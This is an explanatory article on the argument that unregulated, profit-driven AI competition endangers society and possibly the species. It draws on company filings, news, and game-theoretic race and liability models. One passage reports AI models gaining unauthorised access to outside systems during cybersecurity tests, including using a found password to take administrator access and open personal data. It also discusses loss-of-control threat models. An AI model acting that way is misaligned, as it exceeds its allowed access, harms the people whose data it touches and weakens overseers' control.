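# The argument that unregulated, profit-driven AI competition endangers society and the human species

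## What is the argument that competition and profit make AI dangerous?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete with one another for customers, investors, staff and computing power. Many researchers, officials and employees of these companies argue that this competition is dangerous. In their view, each company accepts risks to other people, and possibly to the survival of the human species, that it would avoid if it could count on its rivals to do the same. Critics usually add that the companies carry on despite warnings from experts, some of whom they employ.

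The argument is that commercial incentives can make AI dangerous even if nobody in the industry is reckless or ill-informed. Some of the people who make this argument still work in the industry. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Marks attributed their decision to keep building it to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks made the remarks in a personal capacity, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

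Anthropic is a *frontier developer*, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Capability means what a model can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. Frontier developers commonly publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The company writes this policy and can change it, so what the policy says depends heavily on the pressures on the people who write it.

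### The premises

Written out, the argument has six premises.

1. Arriving first pays. The developer with the best model attracts customers and capital, and a developer that falls behind loses them.
2. Safety work uses time, staff and computing power that could go to capability.
3. Much of the possible harm falls on outsiders.
4. No outside body makes developers hold back.
5. The systems are becoming able to do very large harm.
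6. Warnings do not change this.

If the first four premises are true, developers will tend to take more risk than they would choose if they could all agree to take less. Those premises don't establish how large the risk is, but the growing power of the systems does. The premise about warnings rules out the easiest way the problem might correct itself.

The money behind the first premise is easy to document. In the United States the main competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Chinese developers undercut them with cheaper models. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The debut valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Combs (2026) in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4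 billion a year earlier, and it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI, which is still private, spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. By the end of November 2026 its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, flat over two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both figures are lower than in September because investors showed less interest than the company had hoped.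 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. The analyst firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, puts the total at $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. These last totals cover all capital spending, though AI drives the growth.

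A developer can fall behind and recover, so large sums do not prove that the first to arrive takes the whole market. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI on revenue by August. But the argument depends only on falling behind costing money fairly quickly, and Anthropic's third quarter is a decent illustration. Its revenue grew 45% in three months, which was slow by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', while noting that some people blame the season instead. Mills (2026) also points out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Those payments make it expensive to hold back a new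 model for a few more months of testing.

The S-1 in Mowshowitz's title is Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. It is relevant to several of the premises. Companies list many risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a listed risk is weak evidence of what the executives expect, though better evidence of what the company thinks it could not safely deny.

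Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models, and that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI have disputed that there is an inherent conflict. According to Nolan, they say that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. If that held generally, competing on capability would also improve safety, and the second premise would fail. It probably does not hold generally, because a stronger model can do more damage when it departs from those intentions, so total harm can rise even as failures become less frequent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that more powerful AI will be needed to make later AI safe, but he has also called a race towards models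 that build their own successors risky and supported both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

The third premise rests on the economic idea of an *external cost*, which is harm that falls on people other than the party whose decision caused it, as when a factory pollutes a river that other people drink from. The party deciding has little financial reason to take such harm into account. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. The victims would bear whatever insurers and the company could not pay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote at length about dangers to shareholders and little about dangers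 to everyone else. This is a bit unfair to Anthropic, since a prospectus exists to inform shareholders, but it describes the incentives accurately. For example, Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a passage about models that develop too fast for adequate safeguards, which Anthropic ends by warning that this "could adversely affect our business".

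AI developers do face some laws and lawsuits. The argument's premise about oversight is only that these are too weak, or apply to too few competitors, to change developers' decisions. In September 2026 the leading companies were proposing more independent checks on their models. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) gives critics' reasons for doubting that these would be enough: the systems are too complex to audit in real time, some evaluators have close ties to the industry, and there is far more money behind speed.

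The evidence that AI systems are becoming able to do very large harm is so far indirect. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. The damage was small. *Misalignment* means a model pursuing goals or behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The incidents show that models can get past the limits of a test, but the claim that they could do very large harm is a forecast about more capable systems that act with less supervision.

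More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and researchers have resigned in protest. Whether their employers ignored these warnings is less clear than the argument assumes. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, but OpenAI also began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

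### From harm to society to the end of the species

People often conflate two conclusions. The short-term one is that competition exposes society to harms that developers would avoid if they could coordinate. It depends on the first four premises but hardly on the fifth, because ordinary harms such as fraud, break-ins and bad advice to vulnerable users are enough to support it. The premise about warnings matters only for predicting that this situation will continue.

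The claim about human survival needs the fifth premise in its strongest form, along with several premises not on the list, including that some failures are permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey from the French Center for AI Safety, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. An *existential catastrophe* is therefore human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The distinction matters for policy because societies usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, which they could not do after an existential catastrophe.

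The argument also requires a route to such an outcome. Proponents most often discuss *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Another route is deliberate misuse, for instance to make a biological weapon. Developers would also have to reach dangerous capability before anyone knows how to make it safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A single failure would also have to be enough to cause the outcome. If careful developers and governments could contain the damage done by a careless developer, a race would still do harm, but the species would survive it.

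So a reader can accept the short-term claim and reject the one about survival, or the reverse, without contradiction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that AI cannot be safely scaled at all. Someone who takes that view strictly should expect even a single cautious developer to fail eventually, with competition hastening the disaster but not causing it.

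The premise that the harm falls on outsiders fits extinction less well, because a developer's executives and shareholders would die with everyone else. Most of the harm would still fall on outsiders, since these executives and shareholders are a few thousand people among eight billion, and they would collect a far larger share of the gains than of the losses. Still, self-interest should restrain them more than it restrains a polluter. Proponents therefore rely heavily on developers' apparent belief that if they stop, a rival will run the same risk anyway.

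### Profit, competition and missing oversight

That belief has nothing to do with profit as such. "Profit-driven competition" is shorthand for three causes, each of which can operate without the others.

Even a company with no rivals could neglect harm to outsiders for the sake of profit, because preventing that harm costs money and the benefit goes to other people. Grey and Segerie list this separately, as corporate indifference, and describe companies accepting known risks when profits are at stake. Merging all the frontier developers into one would end the race but would not solve this problem. It would also concentrate a great deal of power in one company.

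Competition does not require a profit motive. Two non-profit laboratories could race for prestige, or because each distrusts the other with the result. States can also race without trying to please shareholders. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, says the United States and China are in an arms race that neither is willing to slow. Jacob Coxon, the engineer whose resignation from Anthropic prompted the remarks by Marks and Hubinger, described similar motives inside the company. He said staff there understand the risks but race anyway because they believe no rival would act as responsibly.

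Anthropic is close to a test case for whether limiting shareholders' power removes the pressure to compete. It is a public benefit corporation, legally required to weigh its safety mission alongside shareholder returns, and its founders hold 50.1% of shareholders' votes, so outside investors have little power to push it towards short-term earnings. Even so, Mowshowitz takes its prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. On this reading, it would accept outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but *pacing* (deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up) would have to apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also takes Anthropic to be telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. This suggests that limiting shareholders' power has not removed the pressure, though the case is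 not a clean test, because a company with $895 billion of commitments needs revenue whatever its charter.

Competition and profit give companies reasons to take risks, and a lack of oversight leaves them free to do so. Airlines compete hard for profit, yet flying is very safe, in large part because regulators can ground an aircraft however much its owner would lose. But a national regulator has no authority over a rival abroad. Rogoff concludes that lasting safety will require some international cooperation, modeled on nuclear arms control.

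### Where critics disagree

Some critics think the danger is overstated. One of them, Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that "human willpower" can work out how to scale these models safely. Others, including President Trump, say existing law and the market are enough, because a company that sells an unsafe product already risks civil or criminal liability. US technology firms argue that rules would do more harm than good by letting China take the lead. Rogoff replies that a catastrophe, unlike a regulator's mistake, may be impossible to correct. Some also suspect that developers' warnings are self-serving, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and strict rules may favor the large companies that can afford to follow them.

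## Why would a developer that values safety still race?

A developer can think racing is dangerous, wish that nobody raced, and still find that racing is its best option. The example below shows how, using numbers invented for illustration.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be Careful or Fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A Fast developer beats a Careful one 80% of the time. Each Fast developer also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which leaves both with nothing. A developer's expected payoff is the prize multiplied by its chance of winning and by the chance of no catastrophe.

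| Payoff to a developer that is... | if its rival is Careful | if its rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 18 |
| Fast | 72 | 40 |

The 72, for example, is 100 × 0.8 × 0.9. Against a Careful rival, Fast yields 72 and Careful yields 50. Against a Fast rival, Fast yields 40 and Careful yields 18. Fast is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers choose it and each gets 40, although each would have got 50 if both had chosen Careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the real industry.

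Only a very large risk ends this race. Fast remains the best choice until each Fast developer adds 37.5 percentage points of risk. At that level, an 80% chance of winning multiplied by a 62.5% chance of survival gives an expected payoff of 50, the same as a Careful developer gets. Just below that level, both developers still race, although together they run a risk of almost 75% and each expects a payoff of about 12.5.

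So far, we have assumed that a developer loses only the prize in a catastrophe. A developer that values safety would count the loss as greater. With the original 10 points of risk, racing is still its best choice unless it counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 220, or 2.2 times the prize.

Distrust of rivals, which Coxon described among Anthropic's staff, instead makes a developer more willing to race. Suppose a developer counts a rival's victory as a loss of 100 instead of zero. Going Fast cuts the rival's chance of winning by 32 points and raises the chance of catastrophe by only 10, so the developer now keeps racing until it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 540. Two developers that care a lot about safety but don't trust each other with the result can therefore race as hard as two that care much less.

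### Giving up safety to win

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of such races, in which developers choose how much safety to give up, and used them to work out where those choices settle. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 report that became a journal article in 2016.

In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum µ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the hostility between teams. A team does not mind who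 wins when *e* is 0, but as *e* rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth the safety level *s* times the hostility *e*. But with *n* teams, the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it now runs extra risk with no benefit. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

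With two fully hostile teams and µ set to 1, the safety level is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take no risk. A larger µ also makes the race safer, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions. The model is a formal version of a *race to the bottom*, in which each competitor lowers its safety standards because rivals might lower theirs.

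Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two fully hostile teams with µ at 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. But when hostility and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, adding teams can even reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race.

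These inputs are all assumptions chosen to make the mathematics simple, and two of them matter a great deal. The first is that even the smallest lead guarantees a win, and the second is that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft paper by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), relaxes both. If a small lead only improves a team's odds, knowing about rivals has a benefit as well as a cost, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The claim that openness is dangerous then holds only where a small lead nearly guarantees a win. Relaxing the second assumption makes the race more dangerous. If the losers' systems can also cause a disaster, the weaker teams that take the fewest precautions add to the risk, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

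*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats safety as a budget decision, whereas Armstrong and colleagues subtract it from a team's score. In this model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking), and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

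They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative, even for the firm that achieves it, yet firms keep racing. This can happen even in the two-developer example if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 210. If both developers are Fast, each expects −2. A developer that switched to Careful on its own would expect −3, because it would still be exposed to its rival's risk and would win less often. If both were Careful, each would expect 50. Wioletta Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. She says a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

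In this model, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. With few competitors, richer firms may spend enough of the extra on safety to make the race less dangerous. This result depends on the economists' starting assumptions that resources are scarce and that firms believe arriving first is enormously valuable. If the model is roughly right, it also helps explain why executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common limits because these relieve the pressure to keep up, so such requests need not be public-spirited.

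### The prize and the risk that nobody counts

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI developers and to explain why. In the model, three developers divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The safety share is fixed at 5%, so they choose only how much computing power to move from serving customers to capability research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

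During this period there is some chance each month of a catastrophe that destroys every developer's stake. The chance rises with capability and with the speed at which capability grows, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Going slower means developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months exposed to the danger at that level. One developer wins a commercial prize at the end, and arriving early improves the odds of winning it. A developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied.

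In Gan's main case, three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a *common rule*, a limit or duty that binds every competing developer at once. Gan's rule sets the same research share for every developer, the one that maximises their total payoff. So 69 months would suit the developers themselves, without counting anyone else's interests.

Gan traces the difference to two forces. One is the contest for the prize. When a single developer speeds up, it takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, but when all of them speed up equally nobody's odds change and the industry gains nothing from the contest. The other is the share of the danger that each developer ignores. A developer's speed puts all three stakes at risk, and it counts only its own. This is an external cost, although here the outsiders are just the other two developers. (What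 markets do about harm to everyone else is a separate matter.)

The two forces raise the safety benefit a developer requires before it accepts a month of delay. Gan measures this benefit by the cut in cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly danger. Under the common rule, a month of delay is worth it if it cuts the total by 0.0025, just enough to cover the cost of getting the money later. A developer that counts only a third of the danger requires three times as much, or 0.0075. When the contest is added, it requires about 0.083, 33 times the common rule's figure.

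| Gan's main case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No uncounted danger, contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, uncounted danger remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with neither force | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the added risk depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the chance under the common rule. If developers instead start by counting all of the danger, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total difference. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so neither alone produces anything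 close to the full race. A developer that counts a third of the danger behaves as if everything it gains from speed, including better odds of the prize, were three times as large.

Adding competitors also shortens the race considerably in Gan's model. Two developers take about 28 months, while four or more put as much computing power as they can into research and finish in under 15. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on fragmentation, although their model divides a fixed amount of computing power among developers, while Gan's gives each new developer its own.

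The catastrophe probabilities rest on assumptions, not measurements. The 75% and the 18 months come from *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, which calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Everything else in the last column of the table follows from the 75% and from other assumptions. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows what would have to be true for developers to race at this speed, but it isn't evidence that they will.

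The answer also depends on the level of danger. Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the chance by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case, and the contest accounts for 44% of the difference on average. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, developers don't spend half their computing power on research, however strong the contest is. That is a bit awkward, because the median estimates of AI risk in surveys of AI researchers tend to be 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than general estimates, since it applies only to a world where AI is already taking off at full speed.

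There is also reason to doubt the 69-month figure. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever developers do, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months while capability research gets almost none of it. Investors seem unlikely to pay for that. If the common rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the takeoff takes 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%, still well below 75%. The comparison probably supports only the broad conclusion that the common rule makes takeoff much slower and much safer.

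### When danger stops a race

If developers would also suffer the catastrophe, enough danger should make them stop racing. In the two-developer example, it does so abruptly. Fast is always the best choice below 37.5 points of risk each, and Careful is always the best choice above that.

That sharp switch depends on adding the two risks together. If each Fast developer instead poses an independent risk, so that two 50% risks leave a 25% chance of survival, then between 37.5 and 60 points a developer does best by matching its rival's choice, whether that is Careful or Fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

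In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that expects its rival to keep a promise still does better by breaking its own, so an agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, the developer has no wish to cheat if it is confident that the rival won't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the real race is a stag hunt for anyone who takes catastrophe seriously. In the essay's model, the race becomes a stag hunt at a 50% chance of doom if doom is as bad as winning is good, at 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result for two countries. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of getting it first, although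 the countries may still race.

These are all one-off choices. Real developers watch each other and can change speed at any time, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. In its model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further capability gets ahead of safety.

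A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's grows. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs, a lower one of (1 − *g*)(α − β) and an upper one of (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum racing speed. In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

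- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and staying level with safety forever is not. Either firm would earn more by racing off, even if the other then raced too.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leader now gains from pausing for a while even if its rival never slows down.

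A developer that values safety can get stuck racing when the danger is in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh calculate what happens at a danger of 0.9 if a firm with a slight lead slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing. The leader gets a short safe period before the rival catches up, and it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the beginning. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

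Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing, but it works only if firms start before capability gets too far ahead of safety. Once the gap is very large, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of danger with little growth in profit, so firms keep racing even in the equilibrium where they would otherwise pace.

Fudenberg and Koh did not estimate any of these quantities from data. They assume two firms, a steady rate of safety progress that the firms cannot influence, particular formulas for profit and danger, and no direct cost of development. They also assume that a firm cares about a disaster only because of the profits it would lose itself. As they point out, firms that cared about the wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

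Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not discourage racing if the catastrophe would hit everyone no matter who caused it. A player then expects the same loss from the catastrophe whether it goes first or waits, so the loss does not affect its choice. A worse catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players go ahead even though they expect to lose by it.

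The two-developer example makes it fairly clear that the disagreement is over whether one developer can reduce the total danger by holding back. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 20% whatever a developer did, because its rival was playing Fast. Against that rival, Fast yields 40 and Careful yields 16, and however bad the developer thinks a catastrophe would be, it subtracts the same expected loss from both, so the loss cancels, as Tan says. In the original version, the developer's restraint lowers the risk from 20% to 10%, and the loss doesn't cancel. Tan assumes a race already under way in which the rival will advance regardless and the loser gets practically nothing. Fudenberg and Koh make the danger depend on the most advanced model, so a leader can reduce it, at least until its rival catches up, but a firm that is behind cannot.

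Tan's assumption is probably too strong for a clear leader. It better fits a developer in a closely matched group, where one developer's restraint would barely change what the group does. A developer may well believe it is in such a group when it isn't, and that belief is enough to keep it racing.

Restraint also depends on rivals being able to see it. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose internal models stay secret for a while before release. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out, so when the danger is in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Information makes restraint possible in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it makes a race more dangerous. Their teams choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. Firms that move repeatedly can respond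 to a rival's cheating, and knowing this discourages them from cheating. AI developers release new models every few months, so the repeated version looks closer to their situation.

Distrust can keep firms racing even when they can see whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but never restart, each suspecting that its rival may never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even though two rational firms would have preferred to stop together. When trust is moderate, faster detection of a rival's stop can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going to see whether the other stops first.

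The paper opens at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI leaders were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. If executives mean what they say, they are describing a stag hunt, or something near it, in which each developer would pause if it were confident that the others would too. But such statements are easy to make, and an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also agree to a pause that was sure to bind everyone, and might then try to get around it.

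### Where the models could mislead

In the models, well-informed developers can end up racing even when all of them would prefer not to. Whether the AI industry is in such a race depends on how well the models' assumptions fit it, and three of those assumptions are open to serious doubt.

**The winner takes everything.** The incentive to race depends heavily on this assumption. In the two-developer example, let the winner take 60 and the runner-up 40, with everything else as before. Going Fast against a Careful rival now yields 50.4 and staying Careful yields 50, so the gain from racing falls from 22 to 0.4. A smaller advantage from speed has a similar effect. If a Fast developer beats a Careful one 55% of the time instead of 80%, both do best by being Careful. Gan's results are almost as sensitive. Halving the strength of the contest lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 29 and lowers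 the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

Today's market looks more like a shared prize than a winner-take-all contest, since several developers sell competing models and the lead in revenue has already changed hands. But developers respond to the prize they expect, which may differ greatly from today's. If AI soon does most of the work of building better AI, a lead of a few months might keep growing, and rivals might never catch up. Anyone who believes this has a reason to race that current market shares don't reflect. The argument that the race will be fierce therefore depends quite heavily on a forecast about AI improving itself, more than people who cite these race models usually acknowledge.

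The results of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both depend on the assumption that safety work always slows development. If safety work also made models more useful, a developer could improve both at once, and the race to the bottom would weaken. Gan's result is more robust in this respect because the developers in Gan's model do the same amount of safety work each month but have fewer months in which to do it. A developer could therefore keep every promise about its safety budget and still contribute to the race.

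A different objection does apply to Gan, and also to Fudenberg and Koh, because they assume that safety knowledge grows at a steady monthly rate, however capable AI is. If OpenAI's Pachocki is right that making later AI safe will take more powerful AI, slowing capability also slows some of the safety research, and a long delay helps less than their models suggest. Gan's equations allow for this, but Gan calculated the published numbers with a constant rate. People could measure how much capable AI speeds up safety research, and they would learn a lot about how much a slower pace would help.

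**Both models assume that the danger ends with the race.** Armstrong and colleagues treat the risk as a single moment of success or failure. Gan counts danger only until the end of takeoff, assuming that a very capable AI still under control could help make its successors safe. This assumption gives developers a safety reason to hurry, since a faster takeoff means fewer months at risk. That reason is stronger when takeoff is short. With a nine-month takeoff, reducing exposure is so valuable that no strength of contest produces the steady 50% research share that Gan set out to explain.

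That reason to hurry weakens if the danger continues after the first developer finishes, and finishing with more safety knowledge becomes more valuable. The winner would also have to worry about rivals that finish later with worse precautions, a possibility that Emery and colleagues' model includes. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, development has no finish line, and a system too capable for current safety knowledge remains dangerous, even during a pause, until that knowledge catches up. Continuing danger seems the more realistic assumption, because developers keep models in use after training them and nobody has identified a level of capability at which the risk would stop.

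Experimenters can test how players behave in such games, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) does with language models, but they cannot learn from a game what prize or risk real developers have in mind. The payoffs in these games also leave out nearly everyone affected. Gan's common rule, for instance, serves the joint interests of three developers. The best pace for the public could be slower, because a catastrophe would do far more harm to other people than to the developers, or faster, if the benefits of better AI are so large that people would lose a lot by waiting.

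## Do markets and liability make developers pay for the risks they create?

In the race models, rivals push each developer to take risks. A developer with no rivals can still take too much risk, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are neither its owners nor its customers.

This example, again with invented numbers, has only one developer. If it is careful, it expects to earn 100. If it goes fast, it sells its product sooner and spends less on testing, which raises its potential earnings to 115. But going fast also brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out those earnings and costs outsiders 1,000. Going fast therefore gives the developer expected earnings of 115 × 0.9 = 103.5, which is 3.5 more than being careful, so it goes fast. Outsiders lose 100 on average.

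That 100 is an external cost. The developer's own stake restrains it a little, since it would choose to be careful if the chance of catastrophe were above 13%. Someone who also counted outsiders' losses would choose to be careful above about 1.3%. Between those two figures, going fast is profitable for the developer but makes people as a whole worse off.

In principle, the outsiders could pay the developer 10 to be careful, and both sides would gain. A factory and a few neighbours might make such a deal. But with AI, the outsiders are almost everybody, many of them don't know about the risk, and each would rather someone else paid. So it is left to governments to tax the risk, forbid it, or make the developer compensate its victims.

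### Deterring a company that cannot pay

A big advantage of compensation over detailed rules is that officials don't need to know how to make AI safe. If the lone developer had to pay the full 1,000, going fast would be worth only 3.5 to it, so it would have a strong reason to solve the safety problems itself.

A catastrophe that also destroys the prize a company is racing for leaves it with nothing to pay damages, however large the judgment, so liability adds nothing to its calculation and it still goes fast. Such a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it cannot pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses this problem. People who can lose only what they own treat any larger harm as if it were equal to the value of their assets, so they take too little care. They also have little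 reason to buy liability insurance, because the premiums would mostly cover compensation that no court could have made them pay.

Liability can deter a company that couldn't pay the full damages. If the lone developer had other assets worth more than 35 that survived the catastrophe, a 10% chance of losing them would outweigh its gain of 3.5. Those assets might cover very little of a 1,000 loss, but the developer would be careful and the loss would not happen. Competition makes deterrence much harder. In the earlier two-developer race, going Fast was worth an extra 22, so a developer would need at least 220 at stake to be deterred, more than twice the whole prize.

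One proposed remedy is compulsory insurance, which makes the developer pay before the catastrophe, while it still has money.

| Rule | Developer's expected payoff if careful | If fast |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 100 | 103.5 |
| Full liability, company can pay | 100 | 3.5 |
| Full liability, company is ruined | 100 | 103.5 |
| Full insurance, priced by risk | 100 | 3.5 |
| Full insurance, same price of 50 for everyone | 50 | 53.5 |

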